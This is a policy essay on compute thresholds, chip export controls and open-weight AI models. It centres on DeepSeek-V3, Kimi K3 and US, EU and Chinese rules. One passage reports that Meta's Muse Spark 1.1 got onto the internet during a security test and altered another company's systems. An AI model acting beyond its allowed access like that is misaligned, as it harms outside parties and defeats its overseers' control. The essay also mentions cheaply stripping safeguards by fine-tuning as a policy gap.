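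DeepSeek's training run was modest, but not implausibly so. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches 2.9 × 10^24 with a different method and predicts roughly the number of chip-hours that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for under two months. If they drew as much power as H100s, they needed less than 3 megawatts, and satellite surveillance may miss even clusters that draw much more. A cluster of that size can therefore train a strong model without being conspicuous from outside.

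Many commentators concluded that US restrictions on chip sales to China had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use limited computing resources more efficiently.

Heim and Huang replied that the controls hadn't had time to work. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first rules, and the United States didn't restrict it until October 2023. China was still running data centres it had built before then. Heim and Huang also thought DeepSeek's efficiency probably came from having plenty of chips to experiment with, since it reportedly had a cluster of 50,000 H800s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named "the embargo on high-end chips" as a bigger problem for the company than money.

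Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* made a similar case in January 2025. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, which would put DeepSeek-V3 in line with the trend. He judged that it came close to American models seven to ten months older. He argued that companies spend such savings on better models, so demand for chips keeps rising, and that export controls were meant to keep China from getting millions of chips, not a few tens of thousands. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, but Liang's complaint supports his view that chips are important.

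The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had broken any rules, and calculated that its methods could achieve the reported efficiency on H800s. It also found that it is hard to work backward from a finished model to the hardware that trained it. An inspector who misses the training run therefore can't easily reconstruct it from the published weights.

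### Kimi K3 and the disputed chips

The controls had almost three years to take effect before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Heim and Huang had predicted that the controls would significantly affect Chinese frontier models if the next generation needed 100,000 chips. Moonshot seems to have used far fewer, though accounts conflict about which chips it used.

The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from the cloud business of Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. Several sources identified the chips as H200s, the best of Nvidia's older Hopper generation. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement, and it declined to say which chips were involved. The location of the chips is also unclear.

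Other accounts involve Blackwell chips, the newer generation that the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had bought servers with GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed to Bloomberg that the company could get Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but did not specify whether it rented or bought them. Renting them is generally legal, but buying them is not.

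Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* relays a different account, reported by The Information, whose sources said that Moonshot had used Blackwells in the data centres of two Chinese firms. According to the sources, neither firm had enough chips, so Moonshot linked eight-chip servers across several sites. In November, Bloomberg reported on documents for a deal to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At eight chips each, those servers would match fewer than 600 H100s and need well over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so they could not have trained K3 on their own.

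Critics of chip controls cite K3 because a company under those controls trained a model that trailed only two closed ones at launch. The Next Web concludes that the controls "have not worked as intended". Supporters can also cite K3, since every account describes Moonshot going to considerable trouble to get Nvidia chips. A researcher at a large Chinese technology firm told The Information that training a frontier model on Chinese chips is difficult or impossible. Chen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot is also looking for more Blackwells for a much larger successor.

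The supporters have the stronger argument on cluster size, because near-frontier training in 2026 still seems to need thousands of advanced chips. At 40% of their rated speed, 20,000 H200s take about 15 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly five months to reach 10^26. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would have crossed 10^25 FLOP after training on about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used.

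Sastry and colleagues used a cluster of exactly 20,000 chips as their example of something that is hard to hide. Yet months after K3's launch, public reporting had not established which chips Moonshot used or where they were. Alibaba presumably knows, and Chinese officials could ask. A government with authority over the company that runs a large cluster can see it much more easily than a rival government abroad can. K3 is therefore stronger evidence against export controls than against domestic reporting rules, which nobody applied to it.

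### Why scarce chips favour open release

Export controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish weights. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their compute serving users. A company short of chips can't serve many. Moonshot ran K3 on H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia makes for China, and soon had to put new subscribers on a waiting list. After it published the weights, other companies could run the model on their own hardware. Moonshot loses some revenue but gains users it had no capacity to serve.

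Alibaba's behaviour fits this explanation. It owns a large cloud business and has sold access to its biggest models, such as Qwen3-Max, while publishing the weights of smaller ones. A chip shortage can't be the only reason companies publish weights, though, since Meta did so for years without one. But if the explanation is even partly right, one tool of compute governance increases the supply of open-weight models, which are the hardest to govern with other compute rules.

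### Distillation

A developer with limited compute can also distil a stronger model by training on its answers, often with the reasoning that led to them. This avoids having to find good answers by trial and error. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's own R1 models, and its training after the initial run took only 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours. This excludes the compute used to develop R1. The method is also limited because almost all of V3's compute still went into the initial run.

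Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but gave no evidence, according to The Next Web. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation from American models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters cites a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

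The compute estimates leave a sizeable gap that efficiency trends don't explain. Distillation could fill some or most of it, but the estimates can't settle whether it does. If Washington is right about distillation, Chinese open models depend indirectly on the large American clusters that trained their teacher models, and regulators who oversee those clusters still see new capabilities first. However, a threshold that counts only a student model's own compute would still miss that model. Closed developers can at least look for suspicious accounts and block them, but anyone can distil an open-weight model privately, without an account.

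### Decentralised training

Developers might also do without a single large cluster. Howard predicted in 2023 that volunteers would pool their home computers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* applies the idea to cloud oversight. California's bill SB 1047 would have required data centres to verify customers only if they used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. A developer who split a training run among many providers might never reach that threshold at any of them.

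Training one model across distant sites is difficult because the chips must keep combining their adjustments to its weights, and ordinary internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Newer methods let each site train by itself for many steps before exchanging compressed updates. The company Prime Intellect used such methods to train INTELLECT-1 on machines in several countries, finishing in 2024. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, one of the largest runs over the open internet by spring 2026, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

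That is an eightfold increase in under two years, but pooled computers have not yet produced a model near the frontier. Covenant-72B used only about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's compute and about a thousandth of what Epoch estimates Grok 4 used. It would have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach the EU's threshold and 210 times as much to reach 10^26 FLOP.

A company that splits its training among a few data centres poses a more immediate problem, and The Information's account of K3 describes something like this arrangement. A cluster of 20,000 H100s divided equally among three sites would draw a little over 8 megawatts at each, which satellites may miss. The company would still have to buy or rent all 20,000 chips, so inspectors would do better to follow sales records and cloud contracts than to look for very large buildings.

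## How reporting thresholds and export controls treat open-weight models

None of the main compute rules in the United States, the European Union or China automatically stops a developer from publishing a model's weights. The rules differ in what the developer must do before release and in who is responsible for copies altered afterwards.

### Duties that begin with training

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. A company had to report its training plans, its safety test results, who owned and possessed the weights, and how it protected them. If the weights were published, anyone might possess a copy. The order did not forbid publication, but it told the Commerce Department to consult the public about models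 with widely available weights, which led to the NTIA's 2024 advice against restricting them.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed permanent rules on regular reporting by developers and on identifying foreign cloud customers, but it never finished them.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and makes no exception for open weights. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model, and letting others download it counts as deployment. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover the security of "unreleased model weights", so that duty ends once the weights are published. The state can seek penalties from a large developer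 that breaks these rules but has no power to approve or refuse a release.

The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and imposes more duties above it. Below the threshold, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free licence is exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Above the threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so the exemption no longer applies. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

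A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's 2025 guidelines expect developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so officials could hear about a model months before its release. The guidelines also treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Without that power, the EU AI Act would treat Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as ordinary open models despite their near-frontier scores.

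These duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and on August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Its November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned high-risk uses, such as software for hiring, and did not change either date. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but for an open model, such an order would affect only the official download.

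Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI promise to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish or securely delete them. They also don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one already available for download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### Who answers for a modified copy

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a published model, for example by fine-tuning it, generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

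Cheap fine-tuning falls far below the European Commission's compute threshold for modified models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need to train it on another 5.2 trillion to reach the threshold. A fine-tuning run on 10 million tokens is about 1/520,000 of that. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently qualify. The threshold spares thousands of small developers from paperwork meant for large companies, but it also exempts a person who strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result. SB 53 has a similar gap because its duties fall on whoever used more than 10^26 operations to train the model.

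California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have left much more of the responsibility with the original developer. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The derivatives included unmodified copies and cheaply fine-tuned versions. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take this care.

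Opponents, including Meta and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argued that this would discourage open release. A developer can't supervise what strangers do with its weights, and an early draft seemed to require it to be able to shut down every copy. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. In August 2024 he also amended the bill so that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would not count as its developer.

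That second amendment protected small companies that build on open models, but it did little for the companies that publish them, which remained responsible for the cheap modifications. Supporters could fairly answer that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. But since fine-tuning removes safeguards cheaply, reasonable care for a dangerous model might have meant filtering the training data or not publishing the model.

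Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Some open models trained with under 10^25 FLOP have since come near the frontier, which supports his point about size, but a lower threshold would have addressed it better than a veto.

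### Export controls on weights

An essay in Just Security cites the backlash against SB 1047 to help explain why the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 covered closed models but not open ones. The rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the US export control list. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

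The export control entry did not apply to weights that a developer had "published", which in export law means made available to the public with no restriction on passing them on. A company could therefore need a licence to send weights to one foreign customer but not to put the same weights online for everyone. This distinction has some logic, because the licence was meant to keep secret weights from particular recipients, and published weights are no longer secret. But it also gave developers a lawful way to avoid the control altogether.

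The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, which was sensible because a foreign buyer could download the better model anyway. If the rule had survived, each stronger open release would have freed some closed models from control, so open developers would in effect have decided how far the rule reached.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The Commerce Department formally removed most of it, including the entry for weights, on November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

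The department had meanwhile found another way to control closed models. On June 12, 2026, it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. Lawfare describes this as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one. The next day, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights under a permissive licence and advertised that anyone could run it, regardless of borders.

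GLM-5.2 was not a full replacement, since it trailed the best closed models by at least four months in AISI's hacking tests. But the episode shows that the same legal power affects open and closed releases differently. The government could cut off Anthropic's models worldwide with one letter because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. A letter to Z.AI would not have disabled any downloaded copy, even if the company had obeyed it.

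### China's draft

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a large model would be restricted if it used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. The parameter test is easier to apply to an open model than the compute test, because anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, while only the developer and its cloud provider know the training compute for certain. The ranking test would cover a strong model below both thresholds, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

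The draft exempts much of what these tests would catch. It does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers (商务部, 2026). Future open-source releases would need a licence, but officials would grant it automatically, more or less as soon as the developer applied, the ministry's spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026). Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would fall outside the controls, but installing a restricted, unpublished model on servers abroad would usually need a licence.

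The draft is therefore strictest on private transfers of technology. Rong traces this concern to Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent whose makers moved to Singapore and agreed to sell the company to Meta. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. The ministry also cites misuse, and the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI. It is unclear how officials would treat a general-purpose open model that is also very good at writing malware.

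Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register listed technologies before transferring or licensing them abroad. The form includes the recipient, the destination and the expected price, which suits a sale better than a public download. The procedure has not held up releases so far. By October 22, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-linked account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). In November, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily called the world's largest open model (*国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次*, 人民日报, 2026).

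For now, the registration notifies the government of a release, but it could become a way to delay one, because officials who know in advance can ask a company to wait. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against treating President Xi Jinping's praise of open source as settled policy. In the same speech, Xi called for AI to stay secure and controllable, and Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. An automatic licence leaves that decision open, since the ministry could later stop granting it automatically to some kinds of model.

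### The American review before release

The United States also reviews some models before release under a voluntary programme, but the government has disclosed little about it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the programme "apparently excludes" open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. He thinks the exclusion gave them more than they needed.

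MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that publishing a model's weights should not excuse a developer from testing it. His example is Meta's Muse Spark. An outside tester's mistake let version 1.1, a closed model, reach the internet during a security test, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the exclusion, the government would have no occasion to review version 1.2, even though nobody could withdraw it once the weights were published.

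Critics reply that such reviews are pointless for open models, since users can remove any safeguards the reviewers checked. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That understates the difference, because a closed developer can block such attempts. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards already removed, much as Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023, so that the results describe the model an attacker would have.

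A review matters less if a developer can ignore the result. MacCarthy calls the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate has reason to fear export controls or some other intervention. That threat is strongest against closed developers, which make their money from continued access to their models. It has to work on open developers before they publish the weights. MacCarthy would therefore ban dangerous open models that fail their assessments and require safety testing for any model sold in the United States.

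### What governments can still reach after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Possible chokepoints are the places a copy of the weights has to pass through, or the equipment it needs, before anyone can use it.

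MacCarthy points out that most people get open weights from a site such as Hugging Face or use them through a large cloud company, and that US law applies to both. A ban on hosting a dangerous model would deter ordinary businesses and make the model harder to find. It would do less to stop a determined group, which needs only one surviving copy. Even Kimi K3's 1,561 gigabytes would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second home connection. MacCarthy accepts that foreign servers are the main weakness of his plan and wants an agreement with China to address it.

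American policy has concentrated on chips instead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, which it credited with "geostrategic value", but left developers to choose between open and closed release. It also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, including a study of chips that can verify their own location. The two policies are consistent if the aim is for the world to build on American models while China struggles to train rivals. They work less well together for preventing misuse, because anyone can download American open weights, including the Chinese companies that the chip controls are meant to slow down.

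The rule that abolished the export entry for weights in November 2026 also extended the controls on chips. Until then, Chinese companies could often use foreign data centres to rent chips that they could not legally buy. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure that combines a chip's speed with its numerical precision. An H100 is rated at a little under 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

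That limit restricts training much more than inference. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a Chinese developer could not easily train a frontier model within the limit. It could still run many copies of a finished model, since a single copy of Kimi K3 needs only eight of Nvidia's newer B300s. The Commerce Department also counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to split a large order among several sites. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The department also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

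Whether the new rule applies depends on who the customer is. A Chinese company needs the chips whether or not it plans to publish its model, so open release does not avoid the control. But a criminal group with no Chinese owner can rent a server and load a Chinese open model, and the rule would not apply. Schiffer argues in Just Security that export controls may still gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases spread innovation around the world. That argument is about competition, and the same limit applies to safety, since chip controls can delay the next model but have little effect on those already published.

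### Kimi K3 under each rule

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Training the model would reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold at about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 FLOP at about 160 trillion.

Moonshot does not seem to have published K3's token count. Epoch estimates that training an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. With 32 billion active parameters, that implies about 30 trillion tokens. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so if Moonshot trained it on the same number of tokens, the total is 6 × (104 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12), or about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be almost twice the European threshold and about a fifth of the American ones.

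| Rule | Trigger | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP | Probably below |
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Probably below |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Probably above |
| US diffusion rule (rescinded) | Closed weights above 10^26 FLOP | Exempt, because published |
| China's draft | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or top-ten ranking | Above 2 trillion, but already public |
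| US remote-access rule | Over about 760 H100s' worth of chips for Chinese-owned customers | Could affect training of its successors |

The EU AI Act is thus the only rule in force that probably imposes duties on Moonshot because of K3 itself. The company would have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU, and assess and reduce the model's risks. Moonshot published the weights six days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Commission could still fine Moonshot, but it might have difficulty collecting from a company with few assets in Europe.

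K3's 2.8 trillion parameters exceed the limit proposed in China's draft, but the draft did not cover K3 because Moonshot had published the weights in July. If Moonshot had still been withholding them, K3 would have needed a licence. K3.1 Pro came out in November, when the interim registration requirement already applied. Under the final list, a similar release would qualify for an automatic licence.

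Users of K3 face almost none of these rules. A European company would take on a developer's duties only if it trained K3 on roughly 10 trillion more tokens. If it used K3 in hiring software, it would come under the Act's rules for high-risk uses once those apply, as it would with any other model. An American who rents eight chips, removes K3's safeguards and runs it privately crosses none of the thresholds in the table.
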